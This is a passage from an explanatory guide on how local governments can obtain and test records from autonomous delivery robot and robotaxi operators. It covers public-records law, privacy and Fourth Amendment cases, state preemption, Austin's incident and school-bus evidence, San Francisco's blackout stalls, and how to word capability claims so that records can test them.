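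The company in the invented town may fear public release most. Once the town holds a log, anyone can ask for it, and the company may have to sue to keep it private. The town can ask for less data, and it can have the company submit two copies, one complete and one for the public, with a reason beside each deletion. Promising confidentiality in the permit would not solve the problem, because a promise does not override a public-records statute. California's act requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so one secret column would not justify withholding a whole table. The town should also agree to warn the company before any release, as the DMV did, so that the company has time to go to court.

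Redactions in federal crash reports can hide the details a city would most want after a crash on its own streets. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, and it publishes the reports. Its order let companies claim confidentiality for the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. The agency sees these details, but a city that downloads the public file may not, so the city should ask the company or the agency for them directly.

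### Personal data

The ten minutes of video will show children leaving school and other passersby, none of whom chose to deal with the company. Waymo's cars carry as many as 29 cameras, according to NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), and video from one of the cars helped Los Angeles police investigate a hit-and-run. Critics suggested that the authorities were using the cars as a mobile surveillance platform. An operator can reasonably argue that every extra copy of such video adds to the risk, and that a small town's computers may be easier to break into than the company's.

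Position logs can identify people too, because a delivery ends at somebody's front door. A trace from a pharmacy to a house reveals something about the person who lives there, even without the customer's name. Justin Sanchez, who sued Los Angeles over its collection of rental scooter data, cited research suggesting that two random points of time and place could identify half the people in a dataset. ACLU of Northern California's *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation (Data Surveillance)* (2020) objects that the city could trace a rider's every move, including all stops.

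In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats location data and recognisable images as personal data. A company may hand them over when the law requires it to, or when a public body needs them for an official task with a legal basis, but it may share only what the purpose requires. The California Consumer Privacy Act also lets businesses comply with local laws and regulatory inquiries. Neither law blocks an audit that has clear legal authority. But a European town that receives the data must itself comply with the GDPR, including by deleting data it no longer needs.

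The town can best answer the privacy objection by narrowing its request. A robot at 6 km/h covers 100 metres a minute, so an hour of positions could include several customers' doors. The town could ask for every position inside the school street between 15:00 and 16:00, and none elsewhere. If there are none in that hour, it should widen the hours before deciding that the parent was wrong, because the robot's clock may be off.

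*Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* tested whether an American city may collect such data at all. The department (LADOT) had made scooter companies report the location of every scooter through the Mobility Data Specification, a format it now also uses for delivery robots. Sanchez argued that this was a search under the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable government searches. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in July 2022. It relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The court reasoned that riders knew the company tracked their trips. It added that the data followed a scooter, which passed from one rider to the next, and could not identify anyone without other information.

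They called their decision narrow and took no view on what would happen if the city shared the data with police or used it to identify the riders. Because a rider brought the case, they also did not decide what the companies themselves could refuse.

The court also did not decide whether the programme complied with the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which limits how state and local bodies obtain data from electronic devices. It held only that Sanchez could not sue under the act, although the state's attorney general can. The act restricts demands for data made to anyone other than a device's "authorized possessor". A company that runs its own robots seems to be their authorised possessor, so a demand to the company looks safe, but a demand to its cloud host looks less safe. The act also restricts taking data directly from a device, so a Californian inspector should not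 plug a cable into a robot without the company's consent.

The court's point about voluntary disclosure has been weaker since June 2026. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police had carried out a search when they obtained about two hours of a robbery suspect's phone locations from Google. The majority refused to apply the third-party doctrine, saying that phone users do not share private information with companies "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Renting a scooter through an app seems to be one of those ordinary things. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information generally.

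*Chatrie* did not overrule *Sanchez*, and it involved police looking for a suspect, whereas LADOT in *Sanchez* was managing its streets with data that carried no names. Collecting data from pavement robots is easier to defend, because nobody rides them and their location data tracks the company's own machines. Robotaxi logs are legally riskier because they record passengers' trips. A city that wants them should plan for a court to call the collection a search. It could then argue that the search was a reasonable administrative one, as the trial judge in *Sanchez* found in the alternative. The appeals court did not decide that question.

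### Police requests for footage

An operator may respond to an auditor with a policy written for police requests. In November 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company considers police access to robotaxi footage only after a formal legal request, such as a search warrant or court order. The company then weighs the scope of each request before releasing anything, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* (2026).

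This protects riders and bystanders but makes some investigations harder. Officers around Phoenix have repeatedly asked for video of hit-and-runs involving Waymo cars and never received it, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026). San Francisco police did get a warrant after a burglar left a yoga studio in a Waymo in January 2026. By the time they filed it in April, the company no longer had the interior video, and the faces in the exterior video were blurred, as Jacobs reported in *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car*.

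Blurred faces frustrated the burglary inquiry because detectives needed to identify a person. They would hardly affect the school-street audit, since a safety auditor needs to know what the machine did. Deleted video would harm both, so on the day the complaint arrives, the town should ask the company to preserve its records. Mawakana was talking about law enforcement, and her statement doesn't justify refusing a regulator that relies on a permit condition.

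The town's ordinance should separate audits from police investigations. It can bar auditors from giving police identifiable records without a warrant, except in an emergency. If auditors find signs of a crime, they can tell the police that a record exists, and the police can apply for a warrant to get it. This rule also protects the audit in court. ZwillGen, a law firm, reads *Sanchez* as leaving open whether police need a warrant for one customer's past trips, and an audit that supplied the police with records would invite a challenge on that question.

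The rule would not stop an operator from volunteering information. In July 2026, NPR reported, Waymo disabled one of its cars in San Mateo and called the police about two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. A town could require each operator to declare how often it makes such calls and how often police ask it for data. These figures should cover only the robots. Google reported nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025, but that total covers all its platforms and doesn't show how many requests concerned Waymo.

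### The right to object before a penalty

The company's own constitutional claim concerns its business records, and the leading case is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Sotomayor (2015), writing for the Supreme Court's five-to-four majority, held that the demand was unconstitutional because owners could not object to a neutral decision-maker before facing the penalty. Even if police had searched a hotel ten times a day for three months and found nothing, the owner would still risk arrest by refusing. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, reads the decision as applying to most government inspection programmes.

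The invented town's permit condition has the same defect if it suspends a robot until the log arrives, with no hearing first. This is easy to fix. Sotomayor suggested an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form that the inspecting officer can issue without probable cause to suspect a violation. A hearing is necessary only if the business objects, which she expected to be rare. The town could let the company use its two business days either to produce the records or to file an objection with a hearing officer from outside the permit office. If the company objected, the town would wait for the officer's ruling before suspending the robot.

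Los Angeles argued that hotels would use the delay to falsify their records. Sotomayor replied that an officer who reasonably suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing, or get a warrant without telling the hotel. An officer cannot guard records on a cloud server in the same way, so the town should require the company to stop all deletion of the requested records as soon as the request arrives, and to lodge a sealed copy with the hearing officer if it objects. The duty to create and keep the records was not at issue in *Patel*.

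A town could try to avoid this rule by classing robots as a "closely regulated" industry, for which courts relax it. The Supreme Court has put only four industries in that group: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. The town could argue that heavy machines on crowded pavements pose a clear risk to the public. The company would reply that delivery robots have no long history of government inspection. Even in a closely regulated industry, the law must limit inspectors' discretion over whom they search and when. A monthly random draw of robots would help to meet that requirement and make it harder for the company to claim harassment.

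Operators can consent to inspections, and a permit can record that consent. A clause that lists the records, the deadline and the purpose is fairly easy to defend in court, especially since the company is asking to use public pavements. A clause that opens all files to any official at any time is much harder to defend, because American courts limit how far a government can require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. In *Patel*, Los Angeles already required every business to have a licence, but the Supreme Court did not accept this as a reason to treat hotels as closely regulated. San Mateo County's ordinance requires businesses to allow inspections on reasonable notice. Notice alone would not satisfy *Patel*, so the county also needs a way to hear objections before it fines anyone.

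A company that signs a permit cannot waive the rights of others who did not sign it, such as a passer-by in the video or a supplier with its own files.

### Records held by a supplier or abroad

The company may say it is willing to hand over the remote commands but that a contractor in another country holds them. This may be true. According to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *The Robot Is Not the Problem*, an opinion paper about robots at sites such as ports and pipelines, customers often cannot see which cloud service processes their robots' data or in which country. The paper adds that customers give up the rights to own and control access to a robot's records by default if the contract does not say who holds those rights.

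The paper mentions the CLOUD Act, a federal law that lets American authorities obtain data held by US providers wherever the servers are. They need a warrant or similar order to use it, and a letter from a permit office does not have that legal force. The contractor can also reply that its own country's law forbids the transfer, and GDPR does restrict sending personal data outside Europe.

The town can avoid these disputes by writing a permit that requires the company to keep its own copy of every remote command in a named place and to include the town's right of access in its supplier contracts. The permit can also count a supplier's refusal as the company's refusal, so that the company can either choose another supplier or accept the penalty. For records of commands that the company has already lost control of, the town may have to settle for a signed statement from the contractor, which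 is weaker evidence than the record.

### Four ways to limit access

When part of an objection is sound, the town and the company can agree on more limited access than a full copy. Each arrangement below would give the town some information about the 15:10 complaint but leave something unchecked.

| Arrangement | What the town could learn | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing at the company's office | Whether the display puts the robot in the school street, and which remote commands it shows | Whether the display matches the stored records |
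| Auditor's query on the company's system | Every second the robot spent in the street, and its speed | Whether the company ran the query on all the records |
| Outside reviewer bound to secrecy | The reviewer's conclusions from the full log and video | The evidence behind those conclusions |
| Blurred or aggregated data | How close the robot came to people, and its average speed | Brief speeding, and how sharply the camera films faces |

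Viewing the logs without taking a copy suits a single incident. At one line per second, an hour of logs contains 3,600 lines, which a person can follow as a replay on a map. Because the auditor leaves with only notes, little enters the public record, and the auditor cannot recalculate anything later or go back for a detail that seemed unimportant at the time. It helps to ask on arrival for a few extra hours of logs, which the company has had no time to prepare.

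With a query, the auditor writes the instructions, the company runs them, and the company hands over only the answer. The query can cover all 43.2 million lines from the month as easily as one hour. The company controls the data and could leave records out, but the town can check for gaps using its own sightings. Suppose inspectors have noted 20 robots at known times and places, and the company has left out 10% of its records at random. The chance that all 20 sightings still appear in the results is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the town would notice a gap roughly seven times out of eight. A company that removed only the school-street records would pass this test unless some of the sightings came from that street.

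An outside reviewer can examine the planning scores and unblurred video that the company most wants to protect. California's DMV uses outside experts this way for safety cases. A council that relies on a reviewer has to trust a conclusion it cannot check, so it matters who chose the reviewer and who pays. The arrangement may also be less private than the company expects, because California courts have treated a consultant's files as public records where the city had a contractual right to them.

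Blurring and aggregation protect the most people, but they can also hide the most faults. If a robot drives at 7 km/h for half an hour and stands still for the other half, its average speed is 3.5 km/h, which hides the fact that it broke the 6 km/h cap. If the company rounds positions to the nearest 100 metres, auditors may be unable to tell the closed street from the open one beside it. Face-blurred video can show whether the robot forced a child off the kerb, but auditors can't use it to check the declaration that the robots do not identify people, because the blur removes the detail that face-matching software would need.

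For the parent's complaint, the town should insist on a plain copy of the positions, speeds and command types recorded inside the school street. These records reveal almost nothing about the software, and they include a customer's door only if the delivery was in that street. Blurred video is enough for the rest. If the records show that the robot entered the street and the company cannot explain why, the town can send a reviewer bound to secrecy to read the planning logs.

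## Gather evidence where the law gives no right to the logs

A town can set the permit conditions described so far only if its state lets it issue permits. State law bars cities in Pennsylvania and Texas from doing so for robotaxis. These cities depend on what companies choose to tell them and on records they make themselves, which are better for showing that something went wrong than how often or why.

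### Preemption in Pennsylvania and Texas

Philadelphia's city council held a hearing on 12 May 2026 about Waymo's cars, which the company had been testing in the city for about ten months with a human driver in each. According to PhillyVoice (2026), council members wanted to know what data the cars collect, how police would ticket them and whether the remote-assistance link was secure. Waymo sent written testimony but no witness. Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher said the state had already decided who regulates the cars, and that reopening the matter in the council "ignores the law".

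He was right about who regulates them. Pennsylvania's transport department, PennDOT, has sole authority over the technology. A company it has certified to run driverless cars only has to notify the municipality at least 10 days before it starts. An official from Philadelphia's own transport office did testify at the hearing, but she said PennDOT had yet to answer many of the city's questions about safety training.

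A 2017 Texas law bars cities from imposing "a franchise or other regulation related to the operation" of an automated vehicle, as quoted on the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page. A 2025 law put the state's Department of Motor Vehicles in charge of authorising, investigating and suspending driverless services. The department's new rules took effect on 28 May 2026, according to Texas Standard. A month earlier, an Austin council committee had met to discuss how robotaxis behave in emergencies. Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) reported that Waymo stayed away from that meeting too, and that the company said it had given city and state officials a detailed, confidential account of the incident that prompted the meeting. Such an account may help a fire chief plan, but the council cannot easily test it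 in public against other evidence.

Neither state stops a city from watching its own streets. The Texas clause bars regulation, but a city can record what happens on a public road without requiring anything of the company. Ordering companies to fill in a reporting form would probably count as regulation, so the city's lawyers should review any such demand first.

### One statewide rule or local control

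Supporters of preemption want uniform rules. A robotaxi may cross several municipal boundaries in one trip, and a company that had to satisfy each town separately might serve none of them. KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) reports that policymakers and transport experts considered Texas's ban on local regulation necessary for the industry to grow. That growth would improve safety if the cars drive better than people do. Adie Tomer of the Brookings Institution told KSAT that the cars already have a much lower fatality rate than human drivers, although an Austin injury lawyer said the vehicles are not ready.

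The state is also better placed to assess a car's software. Few towns employ anyone who can judge whether it predicts a cyclist's path well enough, and it would be wasteful for every town to hire someone.

The first argument for local power is local knowledge of the streets. Austin's police, firefighters and paramedics have watched robotaxis drive through flooded roads and train barricades and disregard officers directing traffic. State regulators can miss such incidents. Before California changed its rules in April 2026, its DMV knew of cars stuck in traffic lanes only through social media and news reports, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Local people also bear the consequences when a car blocks an ambulance.

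Woo and colleagues also argue that cities and engineers should adjust streets and robots together, in repeated rounds of trial and evidence, because a robot's performance depends on surroundings that the city builds and manages, such as kerbs, crossings, signals and signs. They argue that preemption interrupts this process by taking away the city's authority over its part in it. They still want federal agencies to supply expertise and states to provide a framework and fallback protection against harm.

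The arguments for a single rulebook are strong on vehicle design, where 50 local braking standards would help nobody, but much weaker on access to records. A state could keep sole power over permits and still require companies to send each city the records of events on its streets. The rules would stay nearly uniform if every city received the records in the same format. For almost nine years, Texas barred cities from regulating robotaxis without requiring operators to send them these records. It required little more of operators than registration, insurance and obedience to traffic law.

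### Records a city can make for itself

Emergency services keep some of the best evidence, because dispatch systems record the time of every call and message. On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people at an Austin bar, and a Waymo car stopped across the road in front of an ambulance. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* reports that during large emergencies the city emails robotaxi companies to ask them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour or more. Council member Paige Ellis said the companies took about half an hour to act on that night's message, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*.

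The city's email record can prove when the message went out, but only the company's records show when it acted, as with California's emergency closures. The city's records also help to avoid overstating the event. A police officer moved the car within about two minutes, and the head of the ambulance service did not believe the delay had affected any patient.

Parking tickets are more modest evidence, but each one records a vehicle, a place and a time. *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had received $9,325 in Austin parking fines by July 2026, including fines for 64 violations in tow-away zones. Preemption does not prevent ticketing, because driverless cars must obey the same traffic laws as other cars. Like California's notices of noncompliance, tickets cover only what somebody saw and wrote up.

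Transit agencies can use data from their own vehicles to check complaints. If a caller says that a robotaxi blocked the number 38 bus for 15 minutes, the bus's position record will show how long it stood still, and its forward camera may show what was in the way.

Street observation takes more labour, but the observer knows how long they watched. Suppose the invented town lost its permit power and asked the crossing guard to watch the closed school street. The guard should photograph each robot, note the time, its number and its direction, and also log the days when no robot came. If robots entered at random on 14% of school days, the chance of seeing none in 20 school days would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. After 20 school days without a sighting, the town could therefore conclude that robots probably enter on fewer than 14% of school days during the hours the guard is there.

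### Austin's incident database

Austin has collected reports about driverless cars since 2023. That year it set up a task force with its police, fire and ambulance services to share information, Austin Monitor (2023) reported. A public dashboard now shows the reports. Transport staff compile it from other city departments and from calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line, and update it every Monday except holidays. They also pass reports to the companies and the state. When the dashboard began, a member of the city's Downtown Commission complained to KVUE that the companies were leaving this communication to the city.

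The dashboard had 230 entries by March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and The Austin Chronicle counted 248 later that spring. The entries include collisions, near misses, and cars that stalled or ignored the police. In 25% of the incidents reported from July 2023 to June 2026, a robotaxi blocked traffic or ignored police directions, according to an Austin American-Statesman article quoted in Off the Kuff's *More robotaxi safety issues*.

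That percentage is a share of reports and may not reflect how the cars drive. Police officers who direct traffic can report directly to the database, while a cyclist whom a car passed too closely may not know it exists. If officers tired of filing reports, the percentage would fall even if the cars drove the same way. The total also depends on what people think is worth reporting. Early reports to the city ranged from a driverless car nearly cutting off an ambulance to a resident's annoyance at cars passing the house all night.

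The city warns on its page that staff do not validate the reports, that the list may miss events, and that it leaves out anything people posted only on social media. An auditor can do some validation with little effort by marking which entries have a photograph, a police report or a second witness, and publishing those entries separately. The auditor can also compare the list with another source and, if the two are independent, use their overlap to estimate how many events both missed.

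A bigger gap is the lack of data on distance travelled. If reports about one company rise from 10 in a year to 20 while its cars' total distance rises from 100,000 km to 300,000 km, the count doubles but the rate falls from 10 reports per 100,000 km to fewer than 7. The same problem affects comparisons between companies. The Statesman counted 113 Waymo crashes in Austin since June 2025 and 24 for Avride, but Waymo's fleet is much larger, at about 300 cars in the city, so the totals do not show which company's cars crash more often per kilometre. Austin could ask operators for their monthly distance in the city, but it cannot require them to provide it.

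### School buses in Austin

On 17 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a school bus while children were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). That case led Austin's school district to review its own footage. An assistant chief of the district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had reported nothing, but the videos showed repeated violations.

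The cameras sit on the buses' stop arms, the folding signs that swing out while children board. Software picks out likely violations and sends the clips to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff discard the doubtful ones. The district's police review the rest and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains. This system avoids much of the bias in a complaints list because it doesn't depend on bystanders deciding to call. The same process also applies to human drivers and robotaxis.

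By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. In a letter to Waymo that day, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), its lawyers said that five had occurred after the company assured them, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop running its cars when buses were out, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

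Four days later the head of NHTSA's defects office cited the district's count in an email to Waymo. In the email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had stopped operating at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. On 3 December NHTSA sent a formal demand, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), for the software version in each incident, video of any remote assistance, an explanation of the car's decisions, and the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus. The district lacked this last figure, which is needed to turn its count into a rate. A company that does not answer risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

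Waymo reported a recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the cars predicted what others would do, and some that had stopped for a bus then treated themselves as blocking it and drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The district's letter therefore did not lead to the discovery, though it may have hastened the recall.

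The rollout dates also complicate the district's strongest charge. A violation on 10 November might have involved a car still running the old software or one on which the fix had failed. Stop-arm video shows the number plate and the time, but only Waymo could match these to a software version.

The cameras could show even less about the cause of an incident on 12 January 2026, after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin bus. The car's software sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

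On video, this would look much like the fault behind the recall, because in both the car stops and then moves off too soon. The software misjudged the situation in the autumn cases, but in January a person gave it a wrong answer. The remedies differ because changing the software's priorities does not correct a human agent's mistake. An auditor with only the district's footage could prove both violations but could not tell which cause was behind each.

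To help with testing, the district lent seven buses for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars, according to testimony submitted to the Oregon Legislature, but it saw two or three more violations afterwards. Talk1370 reported that another car passed a bus on 25 March and that the safety board added the case to its investigation. The city's dashboard was a less complete source than the cameras. In May, the Dallas Observer (2026) found only two school-bus cases among the dashboard's 31 incidents for the year, although federal investigators already knew of three.

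In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The number of school buses the vehicles have encountered since March would help show whether their behavior has improved.

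### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. That count almost certainly comes from Waymo's data, since nobody in the city could have timed them all. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

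Callers to 311 made only 20 complaints about Waymo cars between 4:30 pm and just after 10 pm, according to a local article reposted by Lightsource. That is about one complaint for every 80 stops, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same period and one call could concern several cars. A city cannot use this ratio to estimate stops from complaints on an ordinary day, because people in a blackout have other worries and may struggle to get a phone signal.

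The two kinds of evidence answered different questions about that night.

| Question | What the city's evidence showed | What the company's evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| How many stops were there? | 20 complaints and 31 dispatcher calls | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more |
| Could the city reach the company? | One call on hold for 53 minutes | About 70 remote staff on duty for the whole fleet |
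| Did the cars hinder emergency crews? | At least three did, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes | Where each car stood and for how long |
| Why did they stop? | The traffic lights were dark | Cars sent a surge of requests for confirmation |
| How did the other cars cope? | Very little | Cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals |

Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to the company, so many cars asked at once that the answers came late (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). The city could not have learned this by watching the cars. But a company that reported only the 7,000 successful crossings would have left out the delayed ambulance, which appears in an account by the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

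Even official summaries of such data need checking. SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but Jacobs reported in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had only a little over 800 in the whole Bay Area. The larger figure must therefore count stops, including repeat stops by the same car.

Mayor Daniel Lurie's text messages became evidence too. At 5:46 pm he told Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 8:24 pm she replied that her staff had cleared all the locations before 7 and should have told him. The messages show when the city asked and when it got an answer. To check whether the streets were clear before 7, the city would need the cars' positions or its own crews' notes.

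San Francisco's supervisors had as little power over Waymo's state permits as Philadelphia's council has over PennDOT's, but Waymo's managers still came to their hearing. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that one manager accepted full responsibility for the communication failures and that the company disclosed the size of its remote staff. A public hearing can produce useful evidence when a company wants to repair its reputation. The city can't count on that, so it should send its questions in advance and publish any that go unanswered.

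A Californian city can now easily audit one of the night's failures. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to see the car's situation. The city's phone system records when a dispatcher calls and when someone answers. If six of the 40 calls in a quarter took more than 30 seconds to answer, the city can prove six breaches without any company records.

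Three days after that rule took effect, more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks, and robotaxis stalled in the traffic again. Some ran out of battery, and tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of the cars. Lurie then wrote to the state's transportation secretary. He asked for rules requiring companies to share live operational data with the city, keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, adapt their routes during emergencies and prove through testing that their cars can handle large events, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

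A live feed of stopped cars would have let dispatchers send a fire engine down a clear street in December. It would help an auditor only if the city saved it, because a map that refreshes every few seconds keeps no record. California companies must now report immobilised vehicles to the state, but those reports arrive after the event and go to the DMV. If the state grants the mayor's request, it should let the city keep the feed for a fixed period and also give it the distance each fleet drives there. The city could then calculate the rates that Austin cannot, though it would still have to ask the company why a car had stopped.

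## Turn the declared capability boundaries into statements that can be tested

Suppose the invented town gets every record it asks for, and the company's brochure promises that the robots "give way to pedestrians". The log shows that a robot stopped 40 centimetres from a child. Nobody can tell whether the company kept its promise, because it never said how much room the robots would leave or at what speed. Before deciding which records to demand, the town should get the company's declarations worded so that a record could prove them false.

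### Collect the declarations and settle conflicts

An operator's declarations are usually spread across several documents that different people wrote for different readers. The permit application contains what the operator told the town, and the instructions for use contain the manufacturer's account of proper use. A safety case, where the law requires one, gives the argument that the system is safe within its operational design domain. Model documentation describes the learned software, and sales material describes features that might attract customers. Companies edit their web pages, so the town should keep a dated copy of each document and record the robot model and software version it describes.

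The documents will sometimes contradict each other. If the application gives a top speed of 6 km/h and the website advertises 10, both may be true, because the motors may be able to reach 10 while a software setting limits the robots to 6. The town should ask the company in writing which figure applies, and hold it to the stricter one until it answers. If the company confirms that a setting limits the speed, compliance depends on who can change that setting. If the company can't explain the difference, the audit should record the contradiction as a finding.

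The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), bars sales literature from contradicting the instructions for use on health and safety. It also ties a machine's "intended use" to those instructions, so an operator who runs robots in heavy snow when the instructions rule snow out is using them in a way the manufacturer did not intend. Any town can get a similar result through a permit condition that makes the application prevail over the company's other documents and requires the company to correct any that conflict with it.

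### "Cannot", "is blocked from" and "is not meant to"

Companies often use these phrases as if they meant the same thing, but each needs different proof.

A robot cannot do a task if it lacks the necessary hardware, such as opening a gate without an arm. An inspector can confirm this kind of limit by looking at the robot and its parts list, and the limit holds until somebody changes the hardware.

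A robot is blocked from doing something if it has the means but a control stops it, as with the speed setting. The auditor needs to see the setting, learn who can change it, and check whether anyone has. Trying to push the robot past the limit in a trial adds strong evidence. The claim can become false if an update resets the value.

Saying that a robot is "not meant to" do something describes only an intention. Instructions, training materials and contracts can prove that the company had that intention, but only records of what the robots did can show whether they behaved as intended. Serve made this kind of statement when it replied to the Chicago lawsuits that its systems "are not designed to" identify individuals.

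A company's claim that its robot "cannot" recognise faces may describe a hardware limit or only the current software. A robot whose camera captures only blurred shapes cannot identify a face. If the camera is sharp but the robot has no face-matching software, the claim holds only for the installed version, and only if no server matches the images later. The town should accept "cannot" only for hardware limits. For everything else, the company should name the control that blocks the behaviour or admit that there is none.

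The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", even if they have said the machine is not meant to be used that way. This covers unintended uses that result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, children will predictably try to ride on a delivery robot. Forbidding this in the manual would not be enough if riding was dangerous and a design change could prevent it.

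### Physical, task, perception and autonomy claims

Physical claims about speed, load, force and stopping distance are the easiest to test, but they still need to state the conditions under which they hold. A robot that keeps to its speed limit on flat ground may exceed it on a hill. Even a small excess matters because collision energy rises with the square of speed. A robot has 36% more energy at 7 km/h than at 6 km/h, since (7/6)² ≈ 1.36. Load also affects collision energy. The European regulation requires mobile machines to show their mass in the "most usual configuration", but a robot with a full cargo box may weigh more.

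A shop that wants to put a humanoid among customers should declare not only its speed but also the greatest force the robot's arms can exert on a person, and how that force was measured. Yang and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI, alleged that the company's humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. Figure denies the allegations.

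Task claims describe the jobs a robot can do and how reliably. *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表* (2026), a template on the Beijing government's website for planning humanoid trials, gives an unusually precise example in which a factory robot plugs test cables into high-voltage battery packs. The robot must recognise the connectors with at least 98% accuracy, place the plug to within 0.5 millimetres, finish each cycle in 15 seconds or less and succeed at least 99% of the time.

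At that pace a robot completes 240 cycles an hour, so a 99% success rate allows 2.4 failures an hour. The example doesn't specify how the robot may fail, and dropping a live connector is much more dangerous than stopping and calling a technician. A task claim about a public place should therefore include the success rate and what the robot does when it fails.

Perception claims cover what the robot can sense and recognise. "Does not identify people" could rule out any of several abilities: detecting a person, tracking them between camera frames, recognising them an hour later, or putting a name to their face. A pavement robot needs to detect and track people to avoid hitting them, so if a town makes the company promise that its robots never track anyone, the company will break the promise or build a more dangerous robot.

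*Shanghai-led standard fills global void in robot vision evaluation* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) describes GB/T 45579-2025, China's national standard for evaluating and classifying robot vision. A vision grade might support a claim that a robot notices small children, but not a claim that the company does not match faces, since better vision makes matching easier.

Autonomy claims cover what the robot decides alone, whether it learns in use, whether it depends on a distant computer, and which actions a person must approve. Dependence on a distant computer is easy to overlook. The main part of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, a robot-control model announced in 2025, ran in the cloud, and a smaller part ran on the robot. The operator of such a system should declare what the robot does when the connection drops. Under the European regulation, a lost connection must not lead to a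 hazardous situation. Stopping doesn't always meet that requirement, for instance if the robot is halfway across a road.

The regulation also limits the supervisory function of autonomous mobile machines to letting a remote supervisor stop or start a machine or move it to a safe position. Suggesting routes, as remote staff do in the invented town, might fall outside those limits. A European town should ask the manufacturer which provision it relies on.

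### Why intelligence boundaries are harder to state

A physical limit can constrain a robot in every situation. If the motors cannot turn the wheels faster than a certain rate, the robot cannot exceed the corresponding speed on level ground, whatever its software commands. The claim "never follows a person" has no such physical limit behind it, because it covers every situation the robot might meet.

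A manufacturer can list hand-written rules, which, as Charisi and colleagues note, stay the same throughout a system's use, but it has no complete list of the skills in a learned policy. Yang and colleagues write that the latest generation of robots can "generalize beyond their original programming". Companies want such robots because one that can manage an unfamiliar kerb needs less help. But a humanoid that learned to open shop doors may also be able to open a medicine cabinet, and the manufacturer may not know until somebody tries.

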